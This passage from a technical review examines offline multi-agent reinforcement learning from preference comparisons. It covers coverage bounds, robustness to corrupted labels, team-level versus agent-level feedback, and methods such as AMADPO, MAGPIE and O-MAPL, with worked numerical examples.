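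Covering whole runs can be exponentially harder than covering single steps. Suppose two robots face the same situation ten times, and in the recordings each independently makes the right choice half the time. Both are right in a quarter of the steps, so the coverage ratio is 4 for one step and 4¹⁰, or about a million, for a whole run. With five robots, the ratios would be 32 per step and about 10¹⁵ per run. These are worst cases, which apply when the reward can depend on the whole run in any way. A reward function with few parameters can generalise from one run to another, and Zhan and colleagues' measure of coverage is then often much smaller. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a different algorithm for single agents, and its guarantee also assumes coverage of whole runs.

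More comparisons are needed when the runs being compared differ widely in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks a run that is better by 10 with probability 0.99995 and one that is better by 12 with probability 0.999994. Almost no realistic number of labels would distinguish these probabilities. Zhan and colleagues' bound accounts for this with a factor κ, which is about 22 when total rewards range from 0 to 3 and about 22,000 when they range from 0 to 10. The number of comparisons grows with κ², so in this theory pairs of runs that are close in quality are much more useful than easy ones.

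### Changing one agent at a time

The count of 45 neighbours is also useful for cooperative teams because a learner can choose which joint actions to evaluate. *Partial Action Replacement* (Jin and Montana, 2025) studies teams with observed rewards. An ordinary Q-function update estimates the value of the next step with all the agents following their new policies, which usually produces a joint action that is not in the data. The paper's simplest method takes the recorded next joint action and replaces only one agent's part. For the two robots, the update estimates the value of the first robot taking a new action while the second takes its recorded one.

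If the recorded agents acted independently, the distribution shift grows only linearly with the number of replaced actions. As this suggests, the results depended on the data. On recordings of random behaviour, replacing one action scored higher than CFCQL, which uses new actions for all agents in its updates, with 77.7 against 62.2 in a navigation task and 89.9 against 68 in a second task. On expert recordings it scored lower than CFCQL, with 97.2 against 112 and 106.5 against 119.7.

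The losses make sense for tightly coordinated experts. If the recorded robots always turned left together or right together, changing one robot's turn creates a combination that never occurred in the data. Updates that change one agent at a time can also miss improvements that need two agents to change at once. Jin and Montana's full method therefore mixes updates that replace one, two or more actions, and gives less weight to updates whose estimated values vary more across several separately trained Q-functions.

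The reward may also be simpler than the number of joint actions suggests. If it is a sum of terms that each depend on two agents, five agents with ten actions each have ten pairs with 100 combinations per pair, so 1,000 numbers describe all 100,000 joint rewards. *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL* (2024) calls the number of agents that interact in this way the interaction rank, and proves that the error from distribution shift then grows exponentially only with the rank, not with team size. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) points out that this guarantee assumes the rank is known, and develops a way to select it from recorded data. When robots carry a table, a low rank is plausible for keeping it level but less so for getting it through the door, where one badly placed robot can block all the others.

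### Smoothing rewards and penalising rare behaviour

Zhang and colleagues also proposed two techniques for the two-phase method. The first influences how the reward model spreads a segment's total reward over its steps, by adding to the usual loss a penalty on the squared difference between the predicted rewards of neighbouring steps. Rewards of 4, 0, 0, 0 and rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 fit the label equally well because both add up to 4, but the penalty is 16 for the first sequence and 0 for the second. Training therefore favours even rewards unless the labels support uneven ones.

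Evenly spread rewards give the policy learner a signal at every step, but some events are sudden. If the robots scratch the table in the third of four steps, the correct rewards might be 0, 0, −4, 0, which incur a smoothing penalty of 32. Spreading the loss as −1 per step incurs no penalty, but wrongly assigns part of the loss to the other three steps. Other comparisons can correct this only if the smoothing penalty is small enough for the labels to outweigh it.

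The second technique penalises behaviour that is rare in the data during policy learning. Zhang and colleagues estimate an action's probability under the behaviour policy and add β times the logarithm of that probability to the learned reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the reward falls by 0.01 for an action that the recorded agents took 99% of the time, and by 4.6 for one they took 1% of the time. If the agents acted independently in the recordings, the logarithms add up, so the reward falls by 23 when five agents each choose a 1% action. This keeps the team's behaviour close to the recordings, as does OMIGA's penalty, which contains the same term.

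The penalty depends on how common an action is, regardless of whether it is good. If nine in ten runs in the dataset are clumsy, the penalty pushes the team towards clumsy behaviour, and only the learned reward counteracts this.

The experiments used small simulated worlds in which agents move around a plane. In one task the agents spread out over a set of landmarks, and another was a game of tag that Zhang and colleagues made cooperative. The researchers compared datasets of expert runs with datasets that also included runs in which a single agent deviated and runs by weaker teams. They see the results as supporting their theory, and report that smoothing improved reward learning and that the penalty made training more stable and effective.

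These results support the theorem less than they appear to. The theorem concerns equilibria among agents whose interests may conflict, whereas in a cooperative task it is enough in principle for the data to cover one good policy. Mixed data more likely helps because comparisons need contrast, and a team of experts provides little of it. Any worse runs would add some. To isolate the value of single-agent departures, an experiment would have to compare them with equally bad runs in which several agents depart at once.

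With seven agents, the trained team did worse than a team acting at random. Seven agents with five actions each have 78,125 joint actions, compared with 125 for three agents, so poor coverage may well be the cause, although larger teams are also harder to train for other reasons. Pessimism did not keep the larger team performing as well as the behaviour in its recordings.

### When some of the comparisons are corrupted

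The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are noisy but not deliberately altered. Nika and colleagues study what happens when an attacker sees the whole dataset and can rewrite a fraction ε of it in any way, including both the recorded runs and the labels. With 500 pairs and ε = 0.02, the attacker can choose ten pairs to rewrite. Careless judges who make systematic mistakes would also fit this model.

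The defence begins by fitting the rewards with a method that trims away the data that fit worst. It then forms cautious high and low estimates of each agent's values, as in the work without corruption, and looks for the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap. Nika and colleagues prove three bounds:

| Coverage | What the learner finds | Error due to corruption grows with | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
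| Uniform | Approximate Nash equilibrium | ε (almost linearly) | Checks every product policy |
| Unilateral | Approximate Nash equilibrium | √ε | Checks every product policy |
| Unilateral | Approximate coarse correlated equilibrium | √ε | Quasi-polynomial |

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker goal. The agents may coordinate their actions through a shared random signal, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. All three bounds grow in proportion to the number of agents. Each contains a corruption term, which does not shrink with more data, and a second error term that does. For unilateral coverage, halving the corruption term requires cutting the corrupted share to a quarter of its value.

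The uniform bound looks the best of the three, but the summary of the results omits a factor in the full statement that grows exponentially with the length of a run. For ten steps the factor is about 22,000, so even 1% corruption could make the bound useless. The theorem also requires a number of comparisons that grows with 1/ε². With ten steps and ε = 0.01, that means on the order of 300,000 comparisons per reward feature, whereas Kou and colleagues had 500 labelled pairs per StarCraft dataset.

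Taken literally, the uniform assumption can't hold, because it requires runs to differ in every direction of the feature space. In Nika and colleagues' model, the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of the features. These probabilities add up to 1, so some fixed weighting of the features equals 1 for every state and joint action. Under that weighting, every ten-step run has a total of exactly 10, so no two such runs differ in that direction. This direction corresponds to the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. It is harmless here because all runs in the model are equally long, so excluding it should repair the assumption.

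The other difficulty is computation. Checking every product policy is infeasible beyond tiny problems. With five agents, ten states and ten actions per agent, there are 10⁵⁰ ways to assign actions for a single time step, even without randomness. The method for coarse correlated equilibria avoids this search, but its running time contains the term (nd)^log(1/ε), where n is the number of agents, d the number of features and ε the share of corruption. For five agents, 100 features and ε = 0.01, the term is nearly 3 trillion if the logarithm is natural, and it grows as ε shrinks.

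These guarantees are of limited use to a cooperative team anyway, since the two robots that both wait have a gap of zero. Treating the team as one learner looks more promising, because Nika and colleagues cite a single-agent result that has the same √ε rate and concerns the return itself, which is what the robots' owner cares about. They leave experiments with their own algorithms to future work.

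## Should people compare whole teams or single agents?

Suppose the two robots' reward at each step is r₁ + r₂, where each term is one robot's contribution. The owner's comparisons of whole runs depend only on this sum. If we subtract any amount c from r₁ and add it to r₂, the sum and the probability of every label stay the same, even if c is different at every step. More comparisons of the same kind therefore can't distinguish a run in which each robot contributed 5 from one in which the first contributed 12 and the second −2.

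The ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner uses only the total, since the best joint policy maximises r₁ + r₂ however we split it. It matters when an algorithm uses r₁ or r₂ separately, for example to decide which robot's recorded actions to imitate.

Restricting what each reward term may depend on can determine the split up to a constant. Suppose r₁ depends only on the first robot's observation and action, and r₂ only on the second's. Any amount c added to r₁ and subtracted from r₂ must then depend only on the first robot's inputs and also only on the second's, so it must be a constant. This argument needs recordings that combine the robots' behaviours freely. If the robots always lift together, the labels can't show whose lifting mattered. The argument also fails when the robots see the same things. For example, if both cameras show the table, c could depend on the table's tilt. Some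 tasks have no correct split. If the team earns 10 when both robots lift and nothing otherwise, each robot's lift is necessary for the whole 10.

### A good agent on the losing side

Kou and colleagues describe a case in which a team verdict teaches one member the wrong lesson. Here it is with invented numbers for three robots:

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
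| Run B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers run A with probability 0.88. If the learner then makes every action in run A more likely and every action in run B less likely, it trains Robot 3 to repeat the worse of its two performances. Such recordings are easy to obtain. Kou and colleagues give the example of several people with different skill levels, each operating one robot.

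A team label works as a noisy label for each member, with more noise in larger teams, but the mistakes partly cancel over many comparisons. Suppose each of five agents is equally likely to be good or poor in any run, and the judge always prefers the run with more good agents, choosing at random when the numbers are equal. When a particular agent is good in one run and poor in the other, the team label favours its good run about 75% of the time. With 20 agents this falls to 63%, and the learner needs about four times as many comparisons to detect the difference.

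One response is to keep the team labels and let a network divide the credit among the agents. Zhu and colleagues do this with their transformer, and *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* derives a separate advantage for each agent (an estimate of how much better its action was than its usual behaviour). Since many splits fit the labels equally well, the network's design and training determine which one it learns. The alternative is to ask the judge about single agents.

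### What each kind of label can reveal

There are two ways to ask. The judge can compare different agents within one run ("the first robot did more than the second"), or the same agent in two runs ("the first robot did better on Monday than on Tuesday"). Whether a label can detect an error in the learned rewards depends on which differences it measures:

| Error in the learned rewards | Whole teams, two runs | Different agents, one run | Same agent, two runs |
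|---|---|---|---|
| Credit moved from one robot to the other in one run | not detected | detected | detected |
| Both robots overrated by the same amount in one run | detected | not detected | detected |
| The same credit moved between robots in every run | not detected | detected | not detected |

Ranking agents within a run does not show whether the run was good, so the rankings need to be combined with team labels or some other reward. Comparing each agent with itself does not show how agents rank against one another.

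Separate labels for each agent don't always show how much each agent contributed. In the theory of coverage, Nika and colleagues assume one label per agent for every pair of runs, but each label reflects that agent's own reward. In a cooperative team all agents share the same reward, so the judge would answer the same question about the team several times. This would reduce noise but wouldn't help to divide credit among the agents.

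### Ranking the agents within a run

*DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024), named for its "dual preferences", combines comparisons of whole runs with comparisons of the agents' contributions. A language model supplies the labels. Kou and colleagues report that the model was GPT-4o and that it ranked the agents' actions at every time step. Kang and colleagues tested the method on SMAC with sparse rewards and report significant improvements over their baselines.

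The two kinds of label complement each other because each reveals an error that the other doesn't. But a judge who ranks actions one step at a time has to guess their consequences. A robot that pauses so that its partner can turn the table looks idle at that step, and the benefit appears only later. Mu and colleagues also object that ranking assumes the agents are comparable, which is doubtful when one carries messages and another moves, or when one fights and another heals.

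*Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of within-run feedback that takes less effort from the judge. Five unmanned boats defend an island in a simulated sea against five faster attackers. The judge marks each defender in a run as good or poor, and the Bradley–Terry model then compares every good boat with every poor one. A run with three good boats and two poor ones yields six comparisons, but a run in which all five are good yields no comparisons.

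The boats already had a policy, trained on a hand-written reward. The researchers added the learned reward to the original one and trained for another 10 million steps, a tenth of the original training. They tried three rules that were not in the original reward: stay inside a circle, don't cross another boat's path, and assign one boat to each attacker. A script written with ChatGPT applied the rules to produce the labels.

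| Rule | Reward-model accuracy, team labels | Reward-model accuracy, agent labels | Rule satisfied, before → after | Island defended, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7% → 72.4% | 85.3% → 84.7% |
| Don't cross paths | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6% → 45.0% | 85.3% → 89.5% |
| One boat per attacker | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6% → 59.9% | 85.3% → 88.7% |

Agent labels made a clear difference for the two rules that involve several boats. Behaviour improved much less than the accuracy might suggest, and after training the boats still broke the crossing rule more often than not. Giving the learned reward a small weight left the defence of the island roughly as good as before, but at a weight of 25 or more, success fell to zero. Kim and colleagues didn't train a policy on the team-label rewards because those reward models had done worse, so we don't know how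 much of the gain in behaviour came from labelling single boats.

They also deliberately corrupted some labels. With 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy on the crossing rule fell only from 99.3% to 95.0%. However, random errors tend to cancel out, which makes them easier to handle than the errors of a person who consistently blames the boat nearest to a collision.

*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent method related to DPM, in which a model that handles images and text compares two robots' camera views and picks the robot that is contributing more. The model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because such models tend to favour one position. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the answers at each step into scores, and a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the sum) turns the scores into shares ψ that add up to 1 across the robots.

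Each robot then receives the environment's reward plus a multiple of γψ(next) − ψ(now). This is called potential-based shaping, and it makes the intermediate values of ψ cancel over a run. With γ = 1 and shares of 0.5, 0.8 and finally 0, the difference is +0.3 and then −0.8, and the total of −0.5 depends only on the starting share. In theory, therefore, bad judgements can slow learning but can't change which policies are best. The environment must still supply a reward for success, so the comparisons supplement that reward rather than replace it.

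The tests used three simulated tasks in which robots could run out of battery and drop out temporarily. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, success rates were 52% for two robots passing through a doorway, 68% for three herding sheep and 46% for four collecting balls. The baselines, which included QMIX and the same learning algorithm without the judge, all stayed below 50%. In one variant, the model directly gave each robot a score between 0 and 1. Training was then unstable and ended with lower performance overall. This supports using comparisons rather than scores, although the two methods performed about equally well on the cooking game Overcooked.

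As judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 agreed with a detailed hand-written reward on only a little over 70% of comparisons, and they made most of their mistakes when all the robots were facing a wall. After training in a simulated copy of a real room, two physical robots got through the doorway in 16 of 25 attempts.

Wang and colleagues also relate their scores to Shapley values, which divide a team's reward according to how much each member adds, averaged over all orders in which the members could join. They show that the scores approach the Shapley values if the judge's preferences already reflect those values. This gives the scores a meaning under ideal conditions, but it isn't evidence that a model can estimate Shapley values from camera images.

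### Comparing the same agent in two runs

Kou and colleagues ask how each agent did in one segment compared with how it did in the other. Their method, AMADPO, first trains a predictor on the pairs that have both team and agent labels, and uses the predictor to label the remaining pairs and score each agent. It then trains the policies directly on those pairs, without running reinforcement learning on a reward.

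The policy training makes the actions in the winning segment more probable, relative to the behaviour policy, and those in the losing segment less probable. Each agent's share in this depends on a weight:

- in the winning segment, agent i gets exp(ρᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ρⱼ/τ), so agents with high scores ρ count most;
- in the losing segment, the scores change sign, so agents with low scores count most.

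The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. If τ = 1 and the predictor recovers the three robots' contributions in the table, their weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 in run A, and 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16 in run B. Without the change of sign, Robot 3 would have a weight of 0.58 in run B, and training would push it strongly away from its better performance.

The formula only limits the damage from this pair. All the weights are positive, so training still pushes Robot 3 slightly away from what it did well in run B and very slightly towards what it did badly in run A. Robot 3 can learn the better behaviour only from other pairs, in which that behaviour was on the winning side. This is less than the paper claims. According to the abstract, the method learns from "both positive and negative segments", and according to the introduction, this includes learning from the good agents in losing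 segments.

Another weakness is that the weights compare agents with one another, but the agent labels do not. If the team's score is an average of the agents' scores, adding 5 to the medical aircraft's score in every segment changes none of the labels, but the aircraft would then get nearly all the weight in every winning segment. A predictor that applies one function to identical soldiers largely avoids this problem, but it can still occur in a mixed team. Kou and colleagues found that their two simpler predictors gave many poor agents above-average weights on two hard maps, even with the agent labels. Their two transformer-based predictors did better.

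The experiments cover the 24 SMAC datasets on which MAPT's reward did so badly. These are averages of the published returns, where 20 is perfect:

| Method | Mean return over 24 datasets |
|---|---|
| AMADPO | 9.6 |
| ICQ with the true reward | 8.9 |
| CPL, a one-phase method adapted from single agents | 7.1 |
| DPPO, another such method | 6.1 |
| ICQ with the Preference Transformer's reward | 5.5 |
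| ICQ with MAPT's reward | 4.6 |

AMADPO learns only from comparisons, yet it surprisingly beat ICQ, which used the true reward, on 19 of the 24 datasets. This is probably because of how the agents were labelled. The researchers built the mixed teams from policies they had sorted into poor, medium and good, and a script labelled each agent by the level of its policy. The true reward doesn't include this information about individual agents, and a person watching the battle wouldn't have it either.

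It is hard to tell which part of the method is responsible. Two of the reward-model baselines in the table also had the agent labels and still did poorly, so the labels alone don't account for the result. The paper doesn't test AMADPO without agent labels or compare it with DPM. In one test, removing the change of sign in the losing segment lowered the return by about 2 to 3.5 points on four datasets. But the same four scores, with two of them swapped, also appear in a test of a different change, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

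### One evaluator for each agent

Mu and colleagues go further and give every agent its own evaluator. An expert on assembly judges the assembly robot, and an expert on testing judges the testing robot. Their method, MAGPIE, fits a reward model for each agent to its evaluator's comparisons, adds up the rewards, and trains the team on the sum with QMIX. Training is online, and the evaluators regularly judge new segments.

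They prove that this leads to a Nash equilibrium. The proof starts with an idealised procedure in which one agent tries a new policy while the others keep theirs, and adopts it if its evaluator prefers the resulting segment. The agents take turns until no evaluator approves of any further change.

The proof relies mainly on two of the assumptions. The first is that an evaluator prefers the new segment if and only if the change raises the team's expected return. Each approved change then raises that return, so with finitely many policies the procedure must eventually stop, at a point where no single change would raise it further. The second assumption, which the proof needs for adding up the rewards, limits how much an approved change can harm the other agents. If the change raises an agent's own reward by 3, the other agents together must lose less than 3.

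The first assumption is hard for evaluators to satisfy. An evaluator whose approval always matches the team's return has to know how the team is doing, yet MAGPIE's selling point is that nobody has to judge the whole team. A better policy also sometimes produces a worse run by chance, so judgements of two single segments cannot always agree with the expected returns.

Even if we grant the assumptions, the procedure can stop at a poor equilibrium. Let each robot choose method A or method B for carrying the table, with these returns for the team:

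| | Robot 2: A | Robot 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot 1: B** | 0 | 5 |

If both robots use B, a switch by either one alone reduces the return from 5 to 0. Both evaluators correctly reject the switch, so the procedure stops at half the best return. It also stops there if Robot 1 starts on A and Robot 2 on B, because Robot 1 moves first and its evaluator approves a switch to B, which raises the return from 0 to 5. Of the four possible starting points, two lead to 10 and two to 5. Both robots would have to switch together to get from 5 to 10, but no evaluator is asked about a joint switch.

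An appendix to the paper gives a stronger result, convergence to the best policy for the learned reward, but it assumes that the best Q-function is a sum of local Q-functions. If it were, the two diagonals of the table would have the same total, but here the totals are 15 and 0. The assumption therefore rules out the games in which the robots have to coordinate their choices.

### Is it safe to add the rewards up?

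In practice MAGPIE maximises the sum of the learned rewards. This could avoid the trap, because a learner that searches over joint policies can compare both-A with both-B directly. Whether it picks the right one depends on the rewards' scales.

Mu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, each learned reward approaches αr + β, where r is the evaluator's true reward, α is a positive scale and β is a constant. The constants do no harm when all runs have the same length, but differences in scale could. The theorem allows each agent its own α, while the next theorem, which concerns the sum of the learned rewards, uses a single α for the whole team. The paper gives no reason between the two theorems why the scales should agree.

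Take the same game and split the returns between the robots:

| | Robot 1's reward | Robot 2's reward | True sum | Sum with Robot 2's reward tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Both use B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tripling Robot 2's reward doesn't change its evaluator's preferences, and both assumptions still hold. But the sum of the two robots' rewards is now higher for B, so the team earns 5 instead of the 10 it could have earned. The theorem is still true, because both robots choosing B is an equilibrium.

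With other numbers, the learner loses even the equilibrium. Suppose a change by Robot 1 raises its own reward from 0 to 3 and lowers Robot 2's from 2 to 0. The team gains 1, and the harm stays within the allowed limit. If the learned reward for Robot 2 is twice the true value, the learned total falls from 4 to 3, and the learner rejects an improvement that one robot could make alone. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes the learned totals equal the true ones, although learned rewards can match all of an evaluator's preferences without matching the totals.

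A factor of three is plausible because the scale of the fitted reward depends on how consistent the evaluator is. If one evaluator notices a given improvement 95% of the time and another notices an equally valuable one 73% of the time, the reward for the first evaluator's robot comes out nearly three times as large. That robot then counts for more, regardless of how much it matters to the task.

MAGPIE partly guards against these mistakes by applying a penalty during reward training whenever the sum of all the learned rewards is lower for the segment an evaluator prefers than for the other segment. This would discourage the mistake in the last example, but it can't prevent the one in the table if both evaluators only compare segments that differ in a single robot's behaviour. A few comparisons of whole teams would address the problem more directly, since they show how much of one robot's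 reward is worth giving up for another's.

The scales caused no visible problems in the experiments. Mu and colleagues used three small tasks in which agents move around a plane or exchange signals, and a simulated phone factory with one agent for each of three stages. Their main baseline was QMIX trained on the true reward. MAGPIE finished slightly below QMIX when three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, and about level with it on the other tasks. It also stayed close to QMIX when the team grew from three agents to six. Removing the penalty made little difference except for some instability late in training.

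All the evaluators were hand-written formulas, which limits what the results can prove. For the assembly stage, the formula rewards local efficiency and finished phones and subtracts points for overflowing buffers and energy use, which are much the same terms as in the true reward. The researchers wrote one scoring rule for each agent, turned the scores into comparisons, and learned the scores back from those comparisons. This tests whether the learning works, but testing whether it saves anyone the effort of designing a reward would require evaluators who have no formula.

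MAGPIE also beat MAPT and an ordinary team-level reward model on the landmark task and in the factory, but the comparison was unfair to both. To imitate an overloaded judge, the researchers gave the team a random label whenever the agents' own labels disagreed. If three agents' labels were independent, they would all agree on only a quarter of the pairs, so the other three quarters of the team labels would be random. Real labels are probably more correlated than that. Even so, a person who sees two robots do much better and one slightly worse doesn't choose at random. Labels based on the team's true return, perhaps with some added errors, would have made a fairer test.

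### What the labels cost

Kou and colleagues count DPM's agent-level labels as 2T × N(N − 1)/2 for each pair of segments, because there are two segments, T steps in each, and N(N − 1)/2 pairs of agents at every step. Their own method needs N. For five agents and segments of 25 steps, that is 500 labels against 5. The table applies the same count to the other methods, for the same amount of recorded behaviour:

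| Method | What the judge decides | Agent-level labels, five agents, two 25-step recordings | Source of the labels in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPM | Which of two agents acted better, at every step | 500 | Language model |
| MARS-RA | The same, asked in both orders | 1,000 | Model that reads images and text |
| Boat swarm | Whether each agent was good or poor in a run | 10 | Script written with ChatGPT |
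| AMADPO | In which run each agent did better | 5 | Script that knew each agent's policy |
| MAGPIE | The same, with one evaluator per agent | 5 | Hand-written rules |

For a dataset of 500 pairs, DPM would need 250,000 agent-level labels and AMADPO 2,500. At five seconds per label, a person would spend about 350 hours labeling for DPM and three and a half hours for AMADPO. The gap widens with team size because the number of agent pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. With ten agents, DPM would need 2,250 labels for each pair in the dataset, and AMADPO would need 10.

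The count somewhat overstates the labeling DPM needs. If the judge ranks all five agents at once, each ranking gives ten pairwise comparisons, so 50 rankings replace the 500 comparisons. A language model can produce those rankings cheaply. Labeling a whole segment, meanwhile, takes longer than five seconds if the judge has to watch both clips, although the judge can answer five questions about the same two clips after one viewing.

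MAGPIE needs few labels per pair, but the total grows because it collects them throughout training. Each round of feedback uses 300 pairs per agent, or 900 judgements for a team of three. The boat study trained each reward model on 10,000 runs, which means 50,000 marks. A script can easily provide this many labels, but few owners of two robots would be willing to do so by hand.

None of these studies compared team labels and agent labels on the same budget, and none used people as judges. A team label takes one judgement and carries some information about every agent, so agent labels may have done better partly because there were more of them. The scripts used as judges also had access to each agent's exact rule or policy, whereas the owner, watching the table tip, would have to work out which robot was to blame.

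## Can a team learn values from comparisons without a separate reward model?

O-MAPL, Bui and colleagues' one-phase method, needs only comparisons of whole teams. It fits the team's Q- and V-functions directly to the labels and uses them to train each agent's policy. This works because we can calculate the rewards that correspond to a team's Q- and V-functions, and then how probable the owner's labels are under those rewards.

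### From rewards to values and back

Suppose for now that the reward is known. O-MAPL uses OMIGA's penalty for departing from the behaviour policy μ, with a strength β (the temperature) in place of α, so the best policy again has the form

π(a|s) = μ(a|s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β).

The probabilities must add up to 1, and only one value of V makes them do so:

V(s) = β log Σ μ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a) / β),

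where the sum runs over all joint actions. This log-sum-exp is a soft maximum. It lies between the average Q under the behaviour policy and the highest Q among the actions that policy takes. For four equally common joint actions with Q-values of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.75, and V is 0.77 at β = 10, 0.90 at β = 1 and 1.36 at β = 0.1.

The soft Bellman equation links the values to the reward. The value of a joint action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

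Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)].

Moving one term to the other side gives the inverse soft Bellman operator:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

Suppose the two robots are in front of the door, γ is 0.9, and turning the table together has a Q of 4 and leads to a situation with a V of 5. The implied reward is 4 − 0.9 × 5 = −0.5. The reward for the turn is slightly negative, but the turn is worth making because of the rewards that follow.

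Hejna and Sadigh (2023) proved in *Inverse Preference Learning* that, for any fixed policy and γ below 1, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function and vice versa. A search over Q-functions is therefore also a search over reward functions.

### Fitting the values to the labels

Hejna and Sadigh used this correspondence to train single agents, and Bui and colleagues extended their method, IPL, to teams. Both put the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry model, so that a segment's total becomes

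R = Σ [Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]],

and the rest of the model stays the same. Training then adjusts Q to make the labels more probable.

This isn't enough by itself, because V has to be the value of the best policy and changes whenever Q does. The algorithm therefore alternates between fitting Q with V held fixed and updating V from the new Q, and this alternation takes the place of a separate reinforcement learning step. Suppose one situation repeats forever, there is only one possible action, and the implied reward that fits best is 1 per step. With γ = 0.9 and V starting at 0, the first fit gives Q = 1, so V becomes 1. The next two fits give Q = 1.9 and Q = 2.71, and the values approach 10, the correct long-run value.

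The constant that comparisons leave undetermined could rise in every round because no finished reward model holds it fixed, and then Q would never converge. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by penalizing the square of each implied reward. When they removed the penalty, the score fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on one dataset for a hopping robot and from 57.6 to 13.8 on one where a robot arm moves a can.

Bui and colleagues instead add the term φ(x) = x − ½x² for every implied reward x. This equals ½ − ½(x − 1)², which is largest at x = 1, so the term pulls rewards towards 1 rather than 0. It also limits their size. If a judge always prefers one single-step segment to another, training on the labels alone would push the two rewards apart indefinitely, but with φ they settle at about 1.34 and 0.66.

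A pull towards +1 per step is an odd choice for StarCraft, because a positive constant favours long battles. If every step had a reward of 1, a 28-step battle would be preferred to a 23-step one with probability 0.993, however badly it went. The labels can counteract this, because comparisons of runs with different lengths carry information about the constant. Bui and colleagues' sample prompt for the language model that labels their data compares two battles of these lengths and includes an instruction to prefer the shorter of two similar battles.

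### Dividing the values among the agents

Like OMIGA, O-MAPL builds the global functions from local ones by linear mixing with non-negative weights:

Q(o, a) = w₁q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + wₙqₙ(oₙ, aₙ) + b,

V(o) = w₁v₁(o₁) + … + wₙvₙ(oₙ) + b.

Another network computes the weights and the constant b from the joint observation and, for Q, the joint action as well. Bui and colleagues chose linear mixing because a two-layer network tends to overfit small offline datasets, and because they prove a convexity property for the linear version.

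Since b can depend on the joint action, the global Q is less restricted than a plain weighted sum. For example, b can be low when one robot lifts and the other waits, because lifting alone tips the table. But in principle b could fit all the labels by itself, and the local Q-functions would learn nothing. O-MAPL could still train the policies in that case because it trains them on the global values.

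### Finding V without listing the joint actions

The log-sum-exp has one term for every joint action, and with continuous motor commands there are infinitely many. It also contains the behaviour policy's probabilities, which the learner would have to estimate. Bui and colleagues avoid both problems with the extreme-V loss, which they take from a single-agent algorithm called Extreme Q-Learning. For each recorded step, let z = (Q(o, a) − V(o)) / β. The loss is the average over the recordings of

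exp(z) − z − 1.

The slope of this loss with respect to V is (1 − the average of exp(z)) / β, so the loss is lowest when exp(z) averages 1. Because the recorded actions are drawn from the behaviour policy, this is the same condition that made the probabilities add up to 1, so minimising the loss sets V to the log-sum-exp.

The loss is 4.39 when V is 2β below an action's Q but only 1.14 when V is 2β above it, which pushes V towards the Q-values of the best recorded actions. The exponential term can also make training unstable. With β = 0.1, an action whose Q is 1 above V contributes exp(10), or about 22,000, so a single overestimated action can dominate an update.

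Sparse data cause another difficulty, because most joint observations in a large task occur only once in the recordings. If the V-function were flexible enough to memorise them, its value at each one would equal the Q of the single action recorded there. Every recorded action would then look exactly as good as expected, and the team would imitate good and bad recordings alike. O-MAPL works only if its networks produce similar outputs for similar observations, so that V reflects several actions.

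### The algorithm

O-MAPL starts from labelled pairs of recorded runs and repeats these steps:

1. For each recorded step, compute the global Q of the joint action and the global V of the next observation. The implied reward is Q − γV.
2. Add up the implied rewards in each run. Adjust the local Q-functions and the mixing network to make the labels more probable, with φ included.
3. Adjust the local V-functions to reduce the extreme-V loss.
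4. Train each agent's policy to imitate its recorded actions, giving each step the weight exp((Q − V)/β).

After training, each agent keeps only its own policy. The policies don't influence Q or V, so the fourth step could also run after the values have settled.

The first step uses the recorded next observation, although the formula requires an average over all possible next observations. This makes no difference if each joint action has only one possible outcome. But if a push is equally likely to lead to a situation worth 6 or one worth 4, and γ is close to 1, the implied reward is off by about 1 in either direction. The same substitution is safe in OMIGA because its squared error is smallest at the average. In O-MAPL, the errors don't cancel exactly because the Bradley–Terry probability is not linear in the reward.

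O-MAPL also uses only labelled pairs, whereas a two-phase method can use unlabelled data too. Hejna and Sadigh improved their results by training V on additional unlabelled data, and O-MAPL could train V this way too.

### A worked example

Two agents each choose once between actions A and B, in a single state. Both mixing weights and β are 1, and the constant is 0. All four joint actions are equally common in the recordings. The local values are q₁(A) = 1, q₂(A) = 0.5, and q₁(B) = q₂(B) = 0.

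| Joint action | Q | exp(Q) | Probability in the recordings | Probability under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| (A, B) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.25 | 0.276 |
| (B, A) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| (B, B) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.102 |

There is no next state, so the implied reward is Q. The judge prefers (A, A) to (B, B) with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 0.82. The average of exp(Q) is 2.46, and its logarithm gives V = 0.90. The new policy therefore chooses (A, A) with probability 0.25 × exp(1.5 − 0.90), or 0.455.

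The agents can reach the same result separately. Agent 1 chooses A with probability e / (e + 1), or 0.731, and agent 2 chooses A with probability 0.622, so both choose A with probability 0.731 × 0.622 = 0.455. This works because Q is a plain sum and the recorded agents chose independently.

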